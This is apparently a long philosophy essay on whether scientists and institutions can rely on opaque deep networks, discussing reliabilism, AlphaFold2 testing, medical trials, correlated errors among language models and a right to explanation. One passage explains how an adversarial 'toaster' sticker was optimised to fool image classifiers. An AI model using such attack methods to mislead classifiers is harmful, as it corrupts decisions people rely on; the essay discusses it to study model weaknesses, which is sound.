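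Now suppose a trained network replaces the pathologist. Nobody can say what makes it treat one doubtful cell as cancerous and another as harmless. Its developers can make it more or less cautious overall, but they cannot defend its individual classifications as the pathologist could defend hers. Koskinen argues that no one can take full, informed responsibility for such choices, so the chain of trust ends at the network and scientists who use it rely on it blindly.

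She gives an example of how strangely such systems can fail. In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured sticker that makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. They thought it worked because classifiers pick out the most striking object in a picture, but they were not certain.

Koskinen grants that scientists can test an opaque program and find it reliable. She thinks computational reliabilism, which justifies results on that basis, describes current practice well but leaves out who is responsible. She does not object to networks that only suggest ideas.

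### Could the scientist and the network share responsibility?

Other philosophers had already asked who is responsible when people and machines produce knowledge together. Koskinen considers three of their answers and finds that none solves the problem.

In Ronald Giere's example of the Hubble Space Telescope, the mirrors, the computers and hundreds of people all help to produce discoveries, but only the people are agents, because only they deserve praise or blame. The example fits the necessary trust view because someone on the staff has the job of understanding and maintaining each piece of equipment. Nobody can fully do that job for an essentially opaque network, so the network becomes what Koskinen calls a "quasi-agent". Scientists depend on it as they would on a colleague, but it cannot be held responsible for anything.

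Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow that a person and a device can form a single extended agent. They require the person to be able to notice when something goes wrong, but not to watch the device all the time. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but she would probably miss a subtler mistake. Koskinen concludes that she can't monitor the classifier well enough to meet the requirement.

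Andy Clark drops the requirement that people monitor a device that has become part of how they think, since they seldom monitor their own memory. On this view an opaque network could qualify as such a device, but Koskinen thinks the view relies too heavily on trust in science. Clark himself expects people to take care when they first adopt a tool. A biologist may stop thinking about a familiar microscope because she, or its designers, could still explain it if a colleague asked. No one can explain an essentially opaque network in this way. Clark and David Chalmers also say that a device belongs to someone's mind only if that person accepts what it delivers more or less automatically, and scientists who keep testing their networks for errors plainly don't.

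Memory is a poor precedent in any case, because historians do not simply accept people's recollections as evidence.

### Are scientists' minds opaque too?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that much AI-based science does not use opaque models. When the data consist of meaningful measurements in a table, transparent methods often do about as well as deep networks. His main objection, though, is to Koskinen's assumption that people must fully understand how a system works before they can take full responsibility for it. Peters thinks it is enough that they can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

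He gives the example of a three-year-old boy, whose brain is more complicated than any network. The boy's parents often have no idea why he does what he does, but they are usually held responsible if he damages someone's property.

The example shows that people can be liable for something they don't understand, but not that they can vouch for it. Parents may have to pay for a window their son broke even if they can't confirm his story about how it happened. Scientists who use a network's results need somebody who can vouch for those results.

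Peters has a better argument, which starts from Koskinen's admission that researchers do not fully know their own minds. If taking responsibility requires full understanding, then nobody, including the researcher, can take responsibility for a researcher's conclusions. That would make human science untrustworthy as well, which Peters considers absurd. On the blog Crooked Timber (2026), Schliesser also grants that human minds are often opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to one another and even to themselves.

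Koskinen had partly anticipated this. In her 2023 paper, she points out that the justification for a scientific claim need not describe how anyone came to believe it, but it must be public so that others can examine it. Later in 2024 she published a response to Peters, which he quotes in his second paper. She requires that someone be able to describe, on request, what a set of classifications is based on and explain the criteria for individual ones. She says scientists can publish everything their colleagues need to evaluate a conclusion, but explanation programs such as LIME and SHAP do not provide this for a network. She also denies that her view excuses developers, who may be morally and legally responsible for releasing a tool even though they cannot take *informed* responsibility for its results.

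Peters (2024) answers with a dilemma in *Living with Uncertainty*. If "everything that colleagues need" includes an accurate account of what went on in the scientist's head, no scientist can provide it. If it doesn't, opacity no longer separates the scientist from the network.

Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist points to deposits of the protein amyloid in one region and says that she has trained on thousands of such scans and that her earlier readings were highly accurate. These are good reasons, and Peters argues that a network with an explanation program could in principle provide similar ones by highlighting part of the scan and reporting its training and accuracy. Developers can check the highlighting by covering that part and seeing whether the network performs worse.

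But the neuroradiologist can give two kinds of reasons for her diagnosis. When she points to the amyloid, a colleague can look at the scan and judge whether it is there and whether it supports the diagnosis. When she cites her training and accuracy, the colleague learns only that she is probably right. If the network highlights a region and the colleague sees amyloid in it, the colleague can assess that reason for herself. If the colleague sees nothing unusual there, she knows which region the network's answer came from, but her only reason to accept the answer is the network's record of accuracy.

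So Peters is right that an opaque mind does not make a scientist untrustworthy, and Koskinen is right that colleagues need public reasons. Koskinen needs to add that opacity is harmful when there are no such reasons. A scientist asked for further support can usually give some, even if it did not originally persuade her. People who have only a network's output, and cannot work out why the network produced it, may have no other support to examine.

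Peters also says that to earn trust, developers must design accurate models together with scientists, have experts validate them, and keep monitoring them afterwards. He adds that the explanations should be understandable, consistent and faithful enough for the purpose, and concedes that explanation programs still need much improvement. He suggests checking whether LIME and SHAP highlight the same features, but this check is weaker than it looks because a program that detects artificial records can fool both.

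He proposes that trust should come in degrees, so that scientists could trust a well-tested opaque model somewhat less than a good colleague but still enough to use it. This seems sensible, and it means that how far to trust a particular model depends on how much its users know and what would happen if it were wrong.

### Testing AlphaFold2

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out a single shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold2, a deep network that DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

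Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. Scientists rely on it although nobody can say everything it learned in training. Ortmann argues that relying on an opaque system requires reliability rather than trust. There must be convincing evidence that the system is reliable for the job in question, and trustworthy researchers must have tested it properly. On this account, people still need to trust the researchers who tested the system, but those researchers need not understand it.

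The most important test was a contest called CASP, which has taken place every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes are unpublished or still being worked out. The competing teams receive only the order of the amino acids, so they cannot adjust their programs to fit the answers. To prevent favouritism, assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing which team made each prediction.

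The usual score compares the predicted and experimental positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. The two structures are laid over each other, and the score is the average of the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and atoms are one or two ångströms across.) Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and a prediction places 140 of the atoms within 1 ångström, 180 within 2, 196 within 4 and all 200 within 8. The percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, so the score is 89.5. In 2020 AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4, far above every other team's.

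An experimenter who signs as Cedric wrote on a mailing list about receiving AlphaFold2's prediction for the group's unpublished protein. The typical error was 0.7 ångströms for one half of the protein and 0.6 for the other, though AlphaFold2 did less well on how the two halves fitted together. Because the group had sent its own results over the internet several times, it briefly suspected fraud. The organisers replied that AlphaFold2 had done just as well on other proteins.

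AlphaFold2 was also tested outside the main contest in spring 2020, when 47 research groups predicted the shapes of ten proteins from the new coronavirus. *Modeling SARS-CoV-2 proteins in the CASP-commons experiment* reports that laboratories later determined two of the shapes and that AlphaFold2's predictions agreed well with them, although its lowest score was 63.

These tests are strong evidence because the answers came from experiments that did not depend on the network. But a biologist with a new protein wants to know whether the prediction for that protein is accurate, and the tests did not settle that. The blog Occam's Typewriter pointed out that only about two-thirds of AlphaFold2's predictions in the 2020 contest were comparable with the experimental structures, and that DeepMind did not know exactly which ones until the assessors compared them.

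AlphaFold2 gives each part of a prediction a confidence score. Agarwal and McShan's *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction* discusses how to interpret these scores, especially for proteins that are not compact and rigid. Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin note that the scores still don't fully match the accuracy that experimenters observe. In the 2022 contest, some predicted protein complexes received different confidence scores although they were about equally accurate.

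Ross's idea of comparing independent models would be hard to apply here. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych 2025) reports that most methods in a later contest, especially the successful ones, incorporated some version of AlphaFold. Two of these methods may therefore agree because both inherited the same mistake from AlphaFold.

AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, but laboratories have determined only a few hundred thousand, so biologists can't test most of the predictions they use. In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova (2025) argues that three plausible claims cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they follow from established scientific principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be deeply opaque.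 She rejects the third, arguing that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a collective enterprise and so can exist even when no individual understands it. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, researchers who compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data reached a more cautious conclusion, that the predictions are best treated as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

Biologists can reasonably use the predictions whichever view is right. A group that designs a drug to fit a predicted shape will probably discover a serious mistake when the drug fails to bind, though it may have lost a year's work by then.

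AlphaFold2 is a good counterexample to the claim that scientists can rely on a device only if someone understands it, but it answers Koskinen's worry about values less well. Checking whether a predicted atom is within an ångström of its measured position takes very little moral judgement. Classifying the pathologist's doubtful cells takes more, because she has to weigh needless operations against missed tumours. A test like CASP could measure how often a network's classifications matched hers, but not whether she had struck the right balance.

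### Neither an instrument nor an expert

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, but argues that the justification differs from those they already use for instruments and experts.

He first denies that a record of success is enough on its own. A network may do very well on test data and then fail in use, because the world contains unusual cases that the test did not. Suppose that 1 child in 5,000 has a kidney disorder and engineers test the dosing network on 1,000 children. There is about an 82 per cent chance that none of them has the disorder. Two networks could get identical scores on this test and recommend very different doses for a child with the disorder. If the engineers knew the rules each network followed, they might see which one would go wrong.

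Next he considers whether a network could be an instrument. Some instruments work by physical causes. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas atom, that electron knocks others loose, and the resulting avalanche makes a pulse of current. This has to happen as long as the voltage is high enough. People can rely on such an instrument before they understand it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody had an adequate theory of how lenses bend light, and people tested for acids with litmus centuries before chemists defined pH.

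This history counts against Koskinen's assumption that someone has always understood the instruments scientists use. But Galileo's telescope gave consistent results because light always passes through a given lens in the same way. No similar law of nature connects a network's output with a child's kidneys. Physical laws guarantee only that the computer running the network does the arithmetic correctly.

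Other instruments, such as weather simulations, work by applying a theory. Scientists rely on a weather simulation because they know which equations it solves, why the method works and when it breaks down. They know the arithmetic a deep network performs but not the principles behind it, so they cannot say when those principles apply.

Duede describes a physicist who accepts a theorem because a mathematician says that it is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but knows that the mathematician is respected and that other mathematicians have reviewed the work. Duede calls these *higher-order* reasons. They are good reasons only because somebody can assess the *first-order* reasons, which are the steps of the proof. Even if a network has first-order reasons for its output, nobody can assess them, so a good reputation would not give scientists a good reason to rely on the network as they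 rely on an expert. This is the same argument as the objection to Ross, applied to scientists.

Duede does not think that explanation programs fill the gap. They estimate how a network's output would change if its input changed, whereas scientists evaluate an expert's reasons directly, without inferring them from how she would answer a different question. This contrast is too sharp, because a lawyer cross-examining a medical witness may also ask what she would have concluded if the blood test had been normal, and the answer can reveal what her opinion depends on. But the lawyer can then ask why the blood test matters, and the witness can point to evidence that other doctors can assess.

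His argument also needs updating in one respect. In 2022 he saw no good reason to believe that networks contain general rules that people could understand, but a year later Nanda and colleagues found such a rule in the small network that does modular addition. Anyone who follows their work can treat that network as an instrument with a known theory, though nobody has yet done the same for a large network.

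Duede concludes that deep networks need a new kind of justification. He sees a promising start in research that studies networks through observation and experiment, much as scientists study nature. He agrees with the objection that the precedent of experts does not carry over to networks, but doesn't think scientists should stop using them. He leaves the details of the new justification for others to work out.

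### Which premises survive?

Nobody has shown that large networks are essentially opaque, so the premise that they are is unproven. The objection can manage without it. A hospital that has to choose a dose today gains nothing from the possibility that researchers will understand the network in 2040. It is enough that nobody can assess the network's reasons in time to use them. Ross accepts this much herself, because her blueprint allows an opaque model only where people cannot explain it in the time available. The weaker version of the objection therefore applies to exactly the models that she would permit. (It does leave room for investigators to reconstruct a decision afterwards, as they might if a child came to harm.)

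The premise that no human can assess an opaque model's reasons is true of models that output only a dose, shape or score, but not of models that also supply reasons people can check for themselves. For example, a mathematician who has read and understood an opaque model's proof isn't deferring to the model.

The remaining premise is that it is reasonable to defer to specialists *because* someone can assess their reasons. This is true of some specialists but not all. A hatchery's owner could rely on chick sexers long before anyone had worked out what they were looking at, because he soon learned whether they were right. People had similar grounds to rely on Galileo's telescope, since they could point it at a distant building and then walk over to look. Deference can rest on results as well as on reasons, and whether the comparison with specialists succeeds for a given job depends on which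 of the two justifies deferring to the specialist.

The main reason to trust AlphaFold2's predictions of protein structures is their record in experiments, which have tested many of them and can test more. Biologists would have accepted a human with the same record, even one who could not explain the predictions, so the comparison with specialists holds, at least for the kinds of protein tested.

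Drug dosing is an intermediate case. Nurses can measure how much of the drug is in the child's blood, and the hospital can compare the outcomes of thousands of earlier patients. But some mistakes do harm before anyone notices them, and doctors guard against those partly by checking one another's reasons. *The epistemic cost of opacity* argues that a doctor who relies on an accurate but opaque system does not know that its answer is right. From the doctor's point of view, the answer could easily have been wrong, so the doctor is lucky when it is correct. Whether or not we call this luck, a doctor who could see that the system had lowered the dose because of the kidney values would be better able to catch an error.

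Verdicts on people are the hardest case for Ross. Suppose a parole board keeps a man in prison because a network put his chance of reoffending at 60 per cent. Nobody will ever know what he would have done if released. The board can check whether about 60 per cent of released prisoners with that score went on to reoffend, but this leaves out the prisoners it refused to release. Even a rate of exactly 60 per cent would not show whether this man's score reflected his conduct or his postcode. Choosing a cut-off also involves a value judgement about how many harmless people may be kept in prison to prevent one crime.

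If a psychologist had written the report instead, the board still could not base its confidence on results, at least not for this man. It would have to rely largely on another psychologist, or the man's lawyer, being able to read her reasoning and challenge it. If her reasoning turned out to be poor, the board should not defer to her. When the network gives only a score of 60 per cent, its developers can answer for how they built and tested it, but the lawyer has no reasoning to challenge.

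## Can tested reliability take the place of checkable reasons?

Biologists rely on AlphaFold2 because experiments have confirmed many of its predictions, even though nobody can follow how it reached them. If a record like that is enough for protein shapes, it might also be enough for diagnoses and drug doses. A hospital could then use a well-tested network even if no doctor could assess its reasons.

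### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this idea for computer simulations. They accepted that most simulations are essentially opaque, and asked how scientists could still be justified in believing the results. Their answer, *computational reliabilism*, adapts Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

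On Goldman's theory, people don't need any evidence that the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists who call a simulation reliable have to give reasons for saying so. These reasons support the program as a whole, so nobody has to retrace how it reached a particular result. They can come from four sources:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with measurements.
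- *Robustness analysis.* Scientists build several different models and see whether they agree. Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated a flu epidemic in Italy twice, once person by person and once with whole populations linked by travel. The two epidemics peaked at nearly the same time, though the second affected 5 to 10 per cent more of the population. The timing therefore probably doesn't depend on how the modellers represented people.
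- *A history of successes and failures.* Programmers reuse methods that have worked before and avoid those that have failed.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists choose a model's assumptions and notice when a result is implausible.

Durán and Formanek think verification and validation usually provide the strongest support and expert knowledge the weakest, but they offer no way to measure how much support each gives. Each test also depends on other methods that must be reliable, and they do not say where this dependence ends.

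Deep networks lack part of the strongest source of evidence for reliability. Engineers can verify that a dosing network does its arithmetic correctly, but they have no equation for the right dose to compare its output with, so they need other evidence that its doses are right.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types: technical performance, such as accuracy on new data; how well the program fits with established science; and whether it survives debate and further testing by people who know the field.

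Durán shows why accuracy isn't enough with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. He treats its score of 0.954 as 95 per cent accuracy, but the figure is the chance that the network scores a criminal's photograph higher than a non-criminal's. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán denies that this justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal, because what counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing connected the network with research on either.

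Durán adds that transparency would not have helped, because a list of the facial features behind the network's verdicts could not justify them. Such a list cannot justify the verdicts, but it can reveal a mistake that the score does not. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West noticed that the features Wu and Zhang reported, such as the curve of the upper lip, change when people smile, and suggested that the non-criminals were smiling more.

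### Medicine without mechanisms

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London argues that doctors already use treatments that work for unknown reasons. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not discover how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists still cannot fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London thinks using such treatments is reasonable, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong and careful tests of outcomes are a better guide. He concludes that doctors should care more about whether a network is accurate than whether anyone can explain it.

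The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, from the late 1980s, supports his distrust of theories. Doctors were giving heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. Any cardiologist could have followed and approved this reasoning. But in the trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

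Still, a network is harder to test than a pill. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a network that stays the same gives different advice for different patients. A trial can show that patients do better on average when doctors follow the network's advice, but some of that advice may still be bad.

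Véliz and colleagues were replying to *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), which applies computational reliabilism to medicine. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program is reliable. They doubt that explanation programs can replace this kind of justification, since those programs may be just as opaque.

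Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief is enough to decide what to do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will probably develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first, so they have to discuss which risk is worse.

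Véliz and colleagues object to this division because value judgements may already be inside the program. A network that recommends chemotherapy may have learned to favour a longer life over a less painful one, and neither doctor nor patient can see this. They also find Durán and Jongsma inconsistent for saying that their view does not require transparency but elsewhere calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient". *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors cannot care properly for patients without being able to explain their diagnoses and treatments, an objection that better test results would not answer.

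Véliz and colleagues also worry about overtreatment. If a network finds a tumour that would never have caused trouble and a surgeon removes it, everyone may count the case as a success. They argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment, not Durán and Jongsma's four sources of reliability. But computational reliabilism can easily include trials, and Durán has since listed them among his indicators of reliability.

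### A trial with 106,000 women

The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other group, a deep network first gave each X-ray a risk score. One radiologist then read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores. The network also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. The final results appeared in 2026.

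| | Radiologists with the network | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers that screening found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared in the two years after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80% | 74% |

False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5 and 1.4 per cent, and the network reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the new method was not much worse.

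The table also gives some idea of the overtreatment problem. Screening with the network found 76 more cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, the other group should have had about 76 more cancers after a clear screening. It had only 11 more, so most of the extra cancers would have appeared later or never, and it will take longer to find out which.

This is good evidence for using the network as the trial did, with radiologists making the decisions. It doesn't show what would happen if the network decided alone. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliability belongs to the whole process that ends in a person's belief, including the person. In their example, a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A new operator may take this as certain, while the robot's developer knows the label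 can be wrong. The same program can therefore be part of a reliable process for the developer and an unreliable one for the operator.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose that a hospital tests its dosing network on 3,000 representative children and finds no wrong doses. The network may still make mistakes. If the chance of a wrong dose is p for each child, the chance of getting through all 3,000 without one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. By the usual convention, we can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

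(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives a p of about 0.001. So at 95 per cent confidence the error rate could be as high as 0.1 per cent, and the network could make up to about 1,000 errors in a million decisions. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases. To show that the network makes no more than one error in 100,000 decisions, the hospital would need about 300,000 clean cases.

The test provides much weaker evidence about small groups of patients. If 1 per cent of the children have a certain kidney disorder, the test includes about 30 of them. Even if the network gives all 30 the right dose, that result is compatible with it giving the wrong dose to up to 9.5 per cent of children with the disorder.

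### Failures behind a good average

Relying on these figures also means assuming that future patients will be like those in the test. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals. Guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from elsewhere.

The first score was partly misleading. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, but only about 1 per cent of those from the other. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. Zech's team found that networks could identify the hospital from an X-ray almost every time, so the pneumonia network could have used this shortcut.

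Even a network that bases its predictions only on the lungs can become misleading when it is used at a different hospital. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other patients. At the first hospital, 340 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The network flags 306 of them and 33 others, so about 90 per cent of its warnings are right. At the second hospital, 10 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The network flags 9 of them and about 50 others, so only about 15 per cent of its warnings are right.

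Patients can also change while the network stays in the same place. Véliz and colleagues imagine a neighbourhood with a toxic factory, where a network has learned to treat doubtful scans as serious cancers. If the factory closes, the network may keep doing this, leading to unnecessary operations. Durán himself grants that a program may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments in the United States with some success, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

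Some errors would pass even a test on perfectly representative records. In a project that Rich Caruana later described, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the records only because hospitals had given these patients intensive care. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of it would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk. The researchers noticed the error because this model consisted of rules that people could read. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same thing and nobody could have checked.

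A randomised trial would probably also have exposed the mistake, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home. Checkable reasons can reveal such an error before it harms anyone.

Tests on ordinary cases also reveal little about how a network performs when someone is trying to make it fail. For example, Tom Brown and colleagues made a sticker designed to get a classifier to label any scene a toaster. Training normally adjusts a network's weights, but they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the sticker, pasting it into many photographs at different sizes and angles, until the network's score for "toaster" rose. In their demonstration, a classifier identified a banana on a table with 97 per cent confidence. When they put the sticker next to the banana, it reported a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. Normal photographs would not have included anything like the sticker, so the classifier's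 average score on them could not reveal this weakness.

### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 lecture, Humphreys objected that reliabilists count errors without considering how bad they are. A face-matching program might be right thousands of times and then identify an innocent person as a murderer. Humphreys called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and thought that a single one could be serious enough to show that the program was not a source of knowledge. Yet one error in 3,000 cases, instead of none, would raise the dosing network's highest plausible error rate only from about 0.10 to 0.16 per cent.

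Some errors cast doubt on how someone reaches their judgments, as well as on how often they are right. A radiologist who misses a faint tumour has made a mistake that her colleagues also make. If she mistook a wristwatch for a tumour, they would wonder what she had been looking at in all her earlier X-rays. The toaster error raises the same doubt about a classifier, so it can count against the machine even though patients go on relying on doctors who make serious errors.

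Durán replied to Humphreys in 2025. He traces serious errors to faults in the evidence for a program's reliability, and proposes a different remedy for each fault:

- *The evidence holds only in certain conditions.* A face-matching program may be reliable until people start wearing surgical masks. Its users should suspend judgement until the masks come off or until developers have adapted the program.
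- *The evidence is of the wrong kind.* Accuracy on photographs was the wrong evidence for a network that claims to recognise criminals. Users who learn of better evidence have to adopt it, even if it counts against the program.
- *Some evidence is missing.* NarxCare, an American program that estimates patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman named Kathryn because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Here Durán wants experts to debate the program's results and, in critical cases, check them.

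He suggests running the program again when an error might be random, since the same serious error is very unlikely to come back by bad luck. Rerunning it would catch a temporary hardware fault. But a trained network normally gives the same answer to the same input, so nearly all its errors would count as systematic.

The other remedies are sensible, but people can apply them only after noticing a problem. Kathryn's case also shows how much these remedies depend on checkable reasons. A doctor who looked through her prescriptions could have seen that some were for animals, but could not have learned this from the program's overall record. Durán concedes that relying on experts in this way is "a partial return to a human-centric epistemology".

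Opacity also makes it harder to repair a program after an error. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the space the software reserved for it. Investigators could find the faulty conversion in the code and explain it, whereas a deep network might have had no single faulty instruction to find.

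Serious errors can be hard to notice. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf, 2025) discusses programs that produce detailed images or structures instead of a label. Some have added a fracture line to an unbroken bone. Rathkopf calls an error "corrosive" if it is seriously misleading and people cannot anticipate it systematically, and he doubts that past success alone can protect scientists from such errors. He thinks they can manage the problem by building known theory into a model's training and by screening out results in which the model has low confidence. Screening works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and it was not for the classifier that wrongly identified a toaster with 99 per cent confidence.

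Durán is still right that no method can rule out every serious error. A hospital has to compare the network with whatever it would use instead. If its pharmacists gave two dangerous doses per 1,000 children and the network at most one, refusing the network on principle would harm children. The hospital could also have pharmacists review any of the network's doses that depart from the usual rate.

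### Does the doctor know?

In *The epistemic cost of opacity*, Eva Schmidt, Paul Martin Putora and Rianne Fijten base their case against such knowledge on the example of a system that predicts whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The patient's doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but can't check its prediction or rule out a malfunction.

The argument might also count against relying on blood tests, because a doctor who reads one can't rule out a faulty machine either. One difference is that laboratory staff know how the machine works and can recalibrate it and repeat the test, so the machine is individually opaque to the doctor.

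The other difference Schmidt and Blatt stress is how much is at stake. They illustrate this with a standard example from philosophy. A man remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays and decides to come back tomorrow. We may well say that he knows the bank will be open if he risks only a small fine, but he ought to check if a mistake would be disastrous. They conclude that a program needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when more depends on it. An error rate of 0.1 per cent may be low enough for deciding who gets an extra scan but too high for deciding who goes without chemotherapy.

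Doctors and patients can rarely judge whether a program meets such a standard, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need to know the program's main parts, how they interact and what problems its developers foresaw. Even a theory that bases trust on testing therefore requires some transparency, because people have to know how a program might fail before they can design good tests.

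### Can models check one another?

A doctor who doubts a colleague's diagnosis can ask another doctor. Ross similarly suggested building several opaque models and checking whether they agree.

The mathematics is encouraging if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose five judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

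(10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three judges are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. The majority of the five is right 94 per cent of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge.

Recent measurements are much closer to the second case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If forecasters' errors are equally large and average out to zero, averaging three forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + 2r)/3, where r is the correlation between their errors. This removes 53 per cent of the squared error at a correlation of 0.2,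 which is typical of people, but only 15 per cent at 0.77, so a second and third model add little to the first.

Choosing better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This was more common when the models were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. Some of this agreement could come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer will be marked as making the same mistake if the key is wrong. But different designs don't guarantee independent errors. Brown's team also made toaster stickers using four networks and found that the stickers could fool a fifth.

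*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) directly tested the effect on voting. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but counting votes could not show which model to believe. Checkable reasons can sometimes show this. If 14 models give one answer and the other cites an article of the civil code that contradicts it, a lawyer can look up the article. If the article settles the question, the lawyer can disregard the vote count.

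## What can a person affected by an opaque decision demand?

Few borrowers can judge a bank's reasons for refusing them a loan, even if the bank gives them in a letter. The same is true of most patients whose insurer stops paying for their care and most prisoners denied parole. But they can take the reasons to an accountant, another doctor or a lawyer. This works if the opacity is individual. If no human could follow how a program reached its decision, a specialist would have nothing to examine, and the person would have to demand something else.

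### A right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions they can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders. One of her examples is IMPACT, a program that Washington, D.C. used to rate schoolteachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of their scores, and these teachers could find nobody to explain the scores.

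On her account, a right must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not be too burdensome. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to influence an institution's rules, plan their lives around them, and get mistakes corrected. A borrower who doesn't know what the bank considers can't do any of these things.

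An explanation might describe the decision-maker's actual motives, the causes of the outcome, or the considerations that count in favour of it. Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people the relevant rule, the main reasons for it, and general information about how to satisfy it, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. They don't usually owe anyone an account of how they actually reached a particular decision.

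She supports this with the example of an Australian program used to find people who had received too much in benefits. The program spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits. The program would treat her as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and the government would ask her to repay benefits she had been entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own files.

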